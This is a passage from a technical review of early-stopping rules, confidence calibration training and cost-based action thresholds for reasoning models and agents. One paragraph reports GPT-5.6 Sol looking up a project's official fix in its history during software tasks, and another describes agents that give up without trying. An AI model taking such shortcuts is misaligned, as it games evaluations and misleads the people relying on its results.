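The test setup can greatly affect how much harm a stopping rule appears to do. Answer Convergence lost 23 to 59 points in tests by Min and colleagues, but 1 to 15 points in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The models and questions also differed, but a gap this large suggests that it is hard to judge a method's risk without knowing the checkpoints and settings used.

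Results varied even more between tasks. In programming, the first 20 tokens of a solution are often just imports and a function name, so high confidence in them is almost no evidence that the program works. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave the methods longer trial answers. They left out methods that need complete trial programs because the checks would take too much computation. No method scored above 0.15 on any model except Gemma 4 E4B.

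On TruthfulQA and HaluEval, which test factual accuracy, stopping early could be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B got 52.4% right without reasoning, 56.9% with full reasoning, and 46.5% with DEER. Comparing DEER only with full reasoning would show a loss of about 10 points, but not that turning reasoning off would have been more accurate than DEER and saved nearly all the reasoning tokens. The test should therefore also compare early stopping with answering without reasoning.

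Nguyen and colleagues separated failed stops made before the model had a reliable answer from those made after it had lost a correct answer or while its answers kept switching. Stopping too soon was the most common failure for most methods on the two models they examined, but it was less common for DEER, EntroCut and Answer Convergence.

### When reasoning continues after the stop

A replay can record a stop even when the model would continue reasoning in its final answer. This was common for Qwen3.5-4B and rare for gpt-oss-20b, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the timing of the stop also mattered. About 20% of Gemma 4 E4B's earliest exits showed signs of continued reasoning, but the rate fell close to zero later in the trace. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose again towards the end, so stopping later does not always prevent the problem.

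When a stopped model continues reasoning in its final answer, the accuracy results can be distorted in either direction. A premature stop can look harmless if the model has room to finish its reasoning there, but with a token limit on the answer, the model may run out of room before reaching a result. Nguyen and colleagues limited final answers to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B continued reasoning the most and had some of the largest accuracy losses, including 11.6 points with DEER and 15.1 with PUMA, so the limit may have contributed.

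Other models show the same problem when researchers try to make them skip reasoning completely. Yang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker, and that telling it to skip reasoning saved only about 6% of tokens. In tests by Min and colleagues, a similar prompt made Nemotron-8B generate 80.5% more tokens than it did in full runs and halved its accuracy. Before trusting any stopping rule, a developer should therefore insert the marker at several points in a few traces and read what the model writes next.

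### Right answers without enough support

An early answer can be right even though the shortened trace doesn't justify it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model rate, from 10 to 100, how well each trace supported its final answer. They compared only traces with right answers, so the additional errors caused by early stopping don't explain the shortened traces' lower ratings.

DEER lowered the average rating for right answers by 3.6 to 27.0 points compared with full runs, depending on the model and test. Most methods lost the most points on TruthfulQA, where a model can often choose the right option before explaining it. On that test, TERMINATOR lowered Qwen3.5-4B's rating by 73.0 points, so many of the model's right answers came with almost no supporting reasoning.

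Full runs had similar faults. Among their lowest-rated traces, 36.1% lacked a sufficient derivation and 49.0% contradicted the final answer. A better stopping rule can't add reasoning that the model wouldn't have written. A high rating also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer, because the judge is given only the text.

Min and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.4 as the judge. DEER's traces scored 46.7 for justification, compared with 51.8 for full runs and 54.8 for PUMA's traces. PUMA's traces were slightly less complete than full runs but more coherent and concise, which may have made the main argument easier to follow. A human reviewer agreed with the judge's preference on 85 of 100 pairs of traces. A rule like PUMA, which waits until the model starts repeating itself, is therefore more likely to keep the derivation than one like DEER, which stops at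 the first confident answer.

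## Training a model so that its confidence is usable

The stopping rules described so far do not change the model. Developers can instead train the model to give a more accurate confidence signal or to end its reasoning sooner. The models in these training experiments have at most about 20 billion parameters.

### Whether reasoning training helps or harms calibration

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about this. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, all of about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten ranges. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. On the TriviaQA trivia questions, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE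 of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its counterpart, though their accuracy was nearly equal. However, the published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical throughout. This suggests a copying error, so six of the 36 comparisons may be invalid.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Raising the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude increased accuracy and reduced calibration error on GPQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more.

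Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. The two studies largely agree on the effect of more reasoning, because Yoon and colleagues also tried forcing models to think longer and found no reliable improvement.

The choice of tasks matters too, because ECE depends on accuracy when confidence barely changes from task to task. A model whose confidence is always 90% has an ECE of 0.05 if it is right 85% of the time and 0.50 if it is right 40% of the time. Some of the overconfidence that Mei and colleagues found on harder questions probably arose because accuracy fell while confidence barely changed.

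They also examined questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. More effort raised the ECE on these questions by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. With accuracy fixed at zero, ECE equals average confidence, so any general rise in confidence increases it. The same rise would have lowered ECE on questions the models always got right. The result shows that further reasoning can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers. But Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

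Yoon and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning improves calibration. They had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from a model's traces, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, the model's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of reasoning with alternatives and backtracking. The benefit therefore seems to come from considering alternatives while answering, and a model can do some of this without special training. Calibration generally improved along the trace, so stated confidence is likely to be less reliable at an early checkpoint than at the end.

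### Adding a Brier score to the reward

The usual reward in reasoning training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so training gives the model no reason to report doubt. It also favours guessing, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0.

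Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same values it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

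Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the reward. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

$$R=y-(q-y)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right on one question and an 80% chance on another:

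| Expected reward | 30% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer reward alone, any stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| RLCR, model states 90% | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| RLCR, model states the true chance | 0.09 | 0.64 |

On the first question, a model that outputs 90% confidence gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, which averages to −0.27. If it outputs 30%, it gets 0.51 if it is right and −0.09 if it is wrong, which averages to 0.09. Overconfidence lowers the average much more on the question where the model is likely to be wrong.

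When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It might not if the logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, replaced the Brier score. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would then have an expected reward of −0.31. The model could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

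On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, with accuracy of 62.1%. The rise in AUROC is evidence that the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because rescaling the old confidence values could not have raised it. But this information was already partly available in the answer-token probabilities of the model trained on right answers alone, which had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72 but were badly calibrated. On six unfamiliar question sets, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.68 compared with 0.60 for token probabilities.

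The main limitation for a stopping rule is that Damani and colleagues trained the model to state its confidence only once, after the answer. Much of the model's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones on HotpotQA could also come from detecting that a paragraph is missing, which is a property of the question and would not change along the trace.

### Rewarding a confidence gap within the trace

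Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM) trains the confidence signal at intermediate points in the reasoning trace. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. During training, RLCM cuts each trace at several preset lengths and makes the model answer four times at each cut. A probe learns to predict the share of correct answers from the model's hidden states. Unlike a probe on a frozen model, it keeps learning as the model changes.

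The software then sorts the cuts into a set $B^+$, where at least half of the trial answers are right, and a set $B^-$, where fewer are. If $C_b$ is the probe's confidence at cut $b$, the margin is the difference between the average confidence in the two sets:

$$R_{\text{margin}}=\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b\in B^+}C_b-\frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b\in B^-}C_b$$

The full reward is 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the margin. Suppose a trace has four cuts with 0, 1, 3 and 4 right trial answers and confidences of 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The margin is $0.80-0.35=0.45$. If the final answer is right, the reward is 1.045.

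An empty set counts as 0 in this formula, so the reward doesn't always compare confidence within a trace. If the answer is wrong at every cut, the margin is minus the average confidence, which discourages confidence throughout, and if it is right at every cut, the margin is the average confidence. A trace that is right from the first cut with 0.90 confidence has twice the margin of the trace above, so the reward also mildly favours reaching the answer early.

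Across five sets of mathematics questions, ordinary GRPO training raised accuracy from 54.3% to 62.1% but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.101 to 0.130. On average, this increase came from underconfidence, although overconfidence grew on the two AIME sets. RLCM reached 61.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.091. It avoided GRPO's increase in calibration error but was only slightly better calibrated than the original model.

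Training at intermediate points seems to matter more than the margin formula. On the 2025 AIME, a Brier penalty applied only to the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.317. Applying the penalty at the intermediate cuts reduced the ECE to 0.171, and replacing the penalty with the margin formula reduced it further to 0.123. In the same study, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.189, worse than GRPO with a probe, so its success on HotpotQA did not carry over to this setup.

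Wang and colleagues then used the confidence signals to stop reasoning on questions from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, with upper and lower thresholds set by Learn-then-Test. All the methods stayed within the error limit, as the procedure is designed to ensure, but they differed in how much reasoning they needed. The thresholds for the GRPO model were too cautious, so it used extra tokens to reach higher accuracy than the target. With RLCR, accuracy moved in steps because the model stated only a few distinct confidence values, which left few useful thresholds. RLCM's accuracy followed the target more closely, and it used fewer tokens than GRPO at similar targets.

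RLCM did better here even though its ECE on AMC was higher than GRPO's (0.070 vs. 0.045). Both figures are for confidence at the end of the trace, whereas a stopping rule depends on how confidence changes before then.

It is less clear whether the model improved or only the probe. Wang and colleagues trained RLCM's probe throughout reinforcement learning, but trained the GRPO model's probe afterwards, on traces from 80 problems. Training a new probe on each finished model with the same 80 problems would separate the two explanations. Confidence-weighted voting, which depends on ranking answers to the same question, gives some evidence of better judgement. Compared with a plain vote, weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for RLCM and 0.4 for GRPO, and lowered it by 0.8 for RLCR.

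### Training a model only to predict its own confidence

Confidence training can also shorten reasoning without a stopping rule. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ConfSFT. The model first writes ordinary traces for past AIME problems. At up to 32 occurrences of "Wait" in each trace, the software obtains a trial answer and computes its confidence as DEER does. It rounds the confidence up to the next multiple of 2%, so 0.713 becomes 72%.

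The software then adds a sentence to the partial trace that begins to state the model's confidence in its answer so far, and trains the model to complete it with "72%". If $L$ is the set of positions holding the percentage, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j\in L}\log \pi(s_j\mid s_{<j})$$

where $s_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it. No other token contributes, so the model isn't trained to copy the trace, shorten it or stop. The labels don't require right answers either. After each round of training, the updated model writes new traces for the next round.

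When the researchers ran the trained models normally, without asking for confidence, the models wrote less:

| Model | Average accuracy, before → after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-8B | 64.1% → 65.2% | −11.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.8% → 60.1% | −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% → 69.5% | −19.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% → 70.8% | −11.1% |

These are averages over two mathematics sets, one science set and two programming sets. The 95% confidence interval for Nemotron-8B's average rise in accuracy barely excludes zero, and the intervals for the other three models' average changes include zero. On LiveCodeBench, however, accuracy fell by 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for gpt-oss-20b, and both confidence intervals exclude zero.

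To find out whether the confidence labels caused the shortening, Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with other targets and tested the models on the 2024 AIME:

| Training target | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: tokens | Nemotron: accuracy | Nemotron: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.7% | 7,065 | 60.0% | 9,996 |
| Own confidence | 48.3% | −11.7% | 58.3% | −9.7% |
| Position in the trace | 46.5% | −7.3% | 61.0% | +1.3% |
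| Whether the trial answer is right | 48.5% | +5.9% | 58.3% | −2.9% |
| Shuffled confidence | 48.7% | −0.1% | 57.1% | +4.0% |

The shuffled labels are the most informative control, because they have the same values as the real ones but no connection to the trace. Training on them produced no saving, so fine-tuning on percentages is not enough by itself. The experiment used only 30 problems, and the researchers also used them to choose which training round to keep. That choice could have favoured rounds with shorter traces, even though the training loss does not include length.

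The models became better at predicting their own token-probability confidence, but this doesn't establish that their confidence became a better guide to whether an answer is right. If a model has high token-probability confidence in a wrong answer, ConfSFT trains it to state the same high confidence. The control that used correctness as the label shortened reasoning little or not at all, which also suggests that the shortening has more to do with the model's certainty than with its accuracy.

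The savings don't follow a consistent pattern, although better judgement about when to stop should shorten reasoning most where more of it is wasted. Qwen3-4B's reasoning became 25.4% shorter on GSM8K's easy questions and 14.3% shorter on the 2025 AIME, while Gemma's became 1.9% and 17.8% shorter.

### Rewarding early right answers

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) trains a model directly to exit early. It has the model write one full trace, cuts the trace at eight random points, and makes the model answer at each. The first correct answer along the trace gets a reward of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, while wrong answers get 0. Training then reinforces answers whose reward is above the average for that trace and discourages the rest.

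With four cuts for simplicity, suppose the answers are wrong, right, wrong and right, and the full run is also right. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.35:

| | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Difference from average | −0.35 | +0.65 | −0.35 | +0.15 | −0.10 |

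S-GRPO discourages the full run even though its answer is right, because the model could have answered earlier. It also gives the full reward to an early answer that is right by luck. The model never outputs a confidence estimate, so S-GRPO produces no signal that a separate stopping rule could use.

Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, S-GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics sets and GPQA by 0.7 to 6.1 points. Dai and colleagues report 35.4% to 61.1% fewer tokens, but the reductions calculated from their token counts are 40.4% to 61.1%. The largest accuracy gain, on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, came mostly from reinforcement learning in general. Ordinary GRPO raised that model's accuracy from 70.0% to 76.0% without shortening its traces, and S-GRPO reached 76.1% with 61.1% fewer tokens.

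A comparison at equal length better shows whether S-GRPO does more than shorten the output. On Qwen3-8B, a simple penalty on long answers saved 40.7% of tokens and reached 82.6% accuracy, while S-GRPO saved 40.6% and reached 84.3%. This is some evidence that the reward designed by Dai and colleagues leads the model to keep more of the reasoning it needs, though the higher accuracy could also come from better reasoning rather than a better choice of when to stop.

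### Tests for better judgement

Total tokens and final accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and its answer settles after 6,000. After training, it writes 7,000. If the answer still settles at 6,000, the model has learned to stop sooner, and the share of tokens after that point has fallen from 40% to 14%. If the answer settles at 4,200, the model has shortened everything in proportion and the share is still 40%. Both changes save 3,000 tokens, but only the first shows that the model has become better at judging when to stop.

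A developer can measure this by collecting trial answers at points along traces from before and after training. For ConfSFT, Hosseini and colleagues classified each sentence by function, such as planning, exploring or verifying, and found that the mix changed little. If the models had mainly learned to skip checks after finding the answer, the share of verification should have fallen. The result fits proportional shortening better, but the evidence is only partial because checks also occur before an answer settles.

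The developer should also sample each question many times and check whether accuracy has fallen on questions that need long traces. A model that has learned only to write less will tend to get more of these questions wrong, and an average dominated by easy questions can hide the drop.

For methods that produce a confidence signal, the most direct test is AUROC computed only between trial answers from the same trace, so that differences in difficulty between questions can't affect it. Confidence must be read the same way before and after training, and any probe must be trained on the same amount of data both times, so that an improvement in the probe isn't mistaken for an improvement in the model.

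## Deciding how sure an agent must be before it acts

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it reasons, takes an action such as running a command or searching the web, and reads the result. When an agent stops reasoning, it may commit, which means it stops gathering information and takes an action or submits a result.

A user can ignore a wrong answer, but a deleted file or a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Later steps also build on earlier ones, so a small mistake can spoil everything after it. But besides thinking for longer, an unsure agent can run a test, look something up or ask the user.

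### The threshold set by the cost of a mistake

Suppose a right result is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$, and abstaining is worth 0. If the result has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of acting is

$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is above 0 only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Loss from a wrong result ($L$) | Confidence needed to act | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
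| 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |

This is Chow's rule, from Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to classify a case. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) derives it for agents that answer medical questions by querying a hospital database. In its results, an agent based on GPT-4o was wrong in 46% of the cases where it answered, and its average score per question fell from +0.08 at $L=1$ to −3.02 at $L=9$. Refusing every question would have scored +0.03 at either value, because a few of the questions had no answer in the database and refusing those was correct.

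$L$ is the loss from a wrong action divided by the gain from a right one. If a good software fix saves an hour and a bad one wastes nine hours, $L$ is 9. Because $L$ depends on the action, the same agent needs different thresholds for different actions. Editing a file under version control has a small $L$ because the agent can restore the old version, while deleting the only copy of a file has a large $L$.

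Abstaining often carries a penalty too. If the penalty for handing the task to a person is $h$, the threshold for acting falls to $(L-h)/(1+L)$. With $L=9$ and $h=0.5$, the agent should act when its confidence is above 0.85 instead of 0.90.

The rule assumes that $p$ is a calibrated probability, but an agent's confidence may not be calibrated. High thresholds are also hard to verify. By the exact binomial test described earlier, a developer who wants 95% assurance that at most 1% of accepted results are wrong needs at least 299 accepted results with no errors.

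### When a further check is worth more than acting

Chow's rule compares acting with abstaining. If the agent can also run a test first, testing may be the best choice even when confidence is already above the threshold.

Suppose $L=9$ and running a test reduces the payoff by 0.05. The test passes 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent acts only if the result passes. If the agent's confidence is 0.80 before the test, there is a 76% chance that the result is right and passes, and a 4% chance that it is wrong and passes. A pass raises confidence to $0.76/0.80=0.95$, which is enough to act. The expected value is $0.76-0.04\times 9-0.05=0.35$.

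| Confidence before the test | Act now | Test, then act on a pass | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −4.00 | −0.48 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.35 | 0 | Test |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0 | Test |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0 | Act now |

With this test available, the agent should abstain below a confidence of about 0.67, test between 0.67 and 0.99, and act without testing above 0.99. If the test cost 0.50 instead, it would be worth running only at confidences between about 0.84 and 0.92.

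More reasoning can serve as a check, but a model that reviews its own work may repeat the original mistake. If the review passes 95% of correct results and 80% of wrong ones, a pass raises confidence only from 0.80 to 0.83, which is still too low for the agent to act. A test that wrong results usually fail is far more useful, even if the model's review took no extra compute.

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents controllers that make this kind of calculation for programming tasks. The controller can run three quick checks, which are a syntax check, a set of public tests and a verdict from a smaller language model. After each check, it updates its confidence with Bayes' rule, then chooses whether to run another check, revise the program, submit it to a full test suite or stop.

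A correct program earns 100 in this setup, and running the full test suite subtracts 90 in one version and 5 in another. When it subtracts 90, submitting a program gains 10 if the program is right and loses 90 if it is wrong, so $L$ is 9 and the threshold is 0.90. When it subtracts 5, the threshold is 0.05.

Papamarkou and colleagues tested six models on nine sets of programming tasks while varying the reward and the cost of running the full test suite. When the suite cost less than about a tenth of the reward, submitting every program worked best. At moderate costs, the controllers did no better than a simple rule that submitted any program that passed the public tests, provided those tests were informative. The controllers did best when the suite cost as much as the reward or more, but their lead there is less impressive because submitting can't yield a net gain at that cost, even if the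 program is certain to be right. The best policy is then to stop at once, which none of the eight simpler policies in the comparison did.

The study also explains why a single confidence threshold can be too crude. An agent might have low confidence because it has not yet run any tests, in which case it should run one. But if its confidence is low because the program has just failed a test, it should revise the program, since running the same test again would give it no new information.

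### Errors over many steps

If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

A threshold that looks strict for one step can therefore be much too low for a whole task. If failing a task has an $L$ of 9, the agent needs a 90% chance of completing the task correctly, which requires about 99.5% accuracy at each of 20 steps. Small losses from stopping early compound in the same way. If a stopping rule lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 98%, the chance of completing all 20 steps correctly falls from 82% to 67%.

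The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally reliable and that the agent cannot repair a mistake. If tests let the agent catch and fix 80% of its errors, the effective accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance of success rises from 36% to 82%.

Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose accuracy per step is 100% on half of the tasks and 90% on the others. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes 56% of tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It describes some runs going well and others going badly off course, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

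Errors can also cause further errors, which makes the formula too optimistic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a simple task. Models were given a list of words with a number for each, then shown one word per turn and asked for the running total. When answering without reasoning, most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

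Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes, even though it was equally long, which is good evidence that the mistakes themselves did harm. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. An agent that cuts its reasoning short to save tokens may therefore lose some protection against its own earlier errors, although the experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning and did not test early stopping.

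### Agents that think instead of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the founding study of agents that reason when they should be gathering information. It defines "overthinking" as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment. Unlike overthinking in the sense used so far, this can happen before any answer is available.

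The researchers ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The models used OpenHands, a framework that lets them edit files and run commands. In some runs, the agent wrote long plans without carrying them out. In others, it issued several dependent actions without waiting for the results, or predicted that it would fail and gave up without trying.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10 for this kind of behaviour, without being told whether the agent had fixed the issue. The paper reports 4,018 runs in one place and 3,908 in another.

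Models with higher average scores fixed fewer issues. Each additional point in the score was associated with a fix rate about 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. That is a ratio of 1.6, although the text describes the reasoning models' average as nearly three times as high.

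Cuadron and colleagues also used the score to choose between runs. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of issues at high reasoning effort, for \$1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for \$400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower score fixed 27.3% for \$800, and doing the same with three runs fixed 30.3% for \$1,200. The two- and three-run costs are exact multiples of \$400, so they appear to leave out scoring costs. The selection results match 27 and 30 issues out of 99, which suggests a test of about 100 issues. The gain from 21% to 27% would then be only about six issues.

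The selection result is the study's best evidence that the score is useful, because it compares runs of the same model on the same issues. But it doesn't show that too much thinking caused the failures. A run with repeated errors is more likely to fail and also more likely to end with the agent giving up, which raises the run's score. In comparisons across models, a weaker model may fail more often and score higher because it has trouble using the tools.

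Two results in the paper support this caution. First, o1 scored slightly higher at low effort than at high effort (2.77 vs. 2.43), so the score does not simply measure the amount of reasoning. Second, when o1 could use its built-in tool-calling format, its fix rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, so the score probably also reflects difficulty with the tool format.

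The score is also weakly validated. Four experts scored 20 runs by hand, and Cuadron and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between the experts and the judge, but they calculated it from the averages of only four models. A correlation of 0.80 then means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models, and one in six random rankings would agree at least as well.

### Changing the reasoning effort on the same tasks

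Later studies varied a model's reasoning effort on the same tasks, which is a better test of whether effort affects performance. Their results are mixed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version, with 20 episodes per setting.

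*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels for eight recent models. The models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but every model failed some command-line tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from its high setting to the next one up, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved, out of 89. However, the researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals at about the rate expected by chance. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that more thinking makes a model more likely to fail a particular task.

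With more reasoning effort, the agents also spent more of their time checking their work. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history in 75.0% of cases at its highest setting, compared with 15.9% at low effort. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, running it without reasoning took 21.5 model calls on average, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

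Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check fails. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. The higher success rate is almost guaranteed, because the rule keeps every low-effort success and gives every failure a second attempt. The lower cost is more informative, but both results depend on a check that reliably detects failure.

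Feedback can matter more than effort. *SWE-Test* (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 look for inputs that expose security flaws in software, with 60 trials per setting:

| Reasoning effort | Success with feedback | Success without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

Feedback raised the success rate by 18 to 25 points at each effort level, while going from low to high effort raised it by 12 to 13. Low effort with feedback also did better than high effort without it, though by only four trials out of 60.

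*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest example of thinking displacing action. High effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks that test whether an agent notices a problem nobody has assigned to it, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort, the model wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It read less of the shared workspace, where the problems were.

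*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes individual runs with the same fault. In one, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, while the version without thinking ran code and got it right. In another, the agent decided an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. A confidence threshold might not prevent such errors, since the agent may be confident precisely because it has not checked.

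### Agents that settle too early

An agent can also settle on an interpretation early and let it guide every later search. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tried to detect this from the model's activations. They use "commitment" to mean settling on an approach internally, which can happen well before the agent's final action.

They gave 100 HotpotQA questions to an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B, which could search, retrieve documents and finish with an answer. The agent attempted each question ten times. At step 4 of each run, the researchers recorded the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token the model had written, then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ runs:

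$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)$$

A high value means that separate attempts at the same question have reached similar internal states, but it doesn't show when any single attempt reached a decision. The researchers measured the overall variation among attempts by dividing the standard deviation of their lengths in steps by the average length.

Questions with more similar activations at step 4 had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35 across 94 questions. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability. The researchers found this by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but the result held after they corrected for the number of combinations. Two other models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

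Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar activations and similar lengths, which explains much of the correlation. Variability correlated more strongly with the similarity of the retrieved text (−0.63), and the link with activations was no longer significant once Mehta and Datta controlled for that similarity. That link was also absent on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful (−0.02, compared with −0.57 on easy ones).

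Similarity also did not distinguish questions the agent usually got right from those where it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. This comparison may be less reliable than it looks, because some answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently. It included 21 questions counted as consistently wrong, but under more lenient answer matching, the standard agent was consistently right on 89 of 100.

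Finally, the researchers tested whether encouraging commitment would help. After step 3, they added an instruction to commit to a strategy, a neutral text of the same length, or nothing:

| Text added | Variability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral text. But more than half of that gap arose because the neutral text made the runs more variable than adding no text did. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant after correction. Accuracy did not improve, though at 92% it had little room to. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction as a general measure, because it can make an agent persist with a wrong interpretation.

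## Checking whether an agent's confidence predicts success

The cost-based threshold for acting assumes that an agent's stated chance of success is close to its real one. To test this, researchers compare the agent's estimates on many tasks with results from checks it can't see. A gate also depends on the agent's behaviour, because an agent may act even when it has good reason to hold back.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

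*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose fixes average 107 lines across four files.

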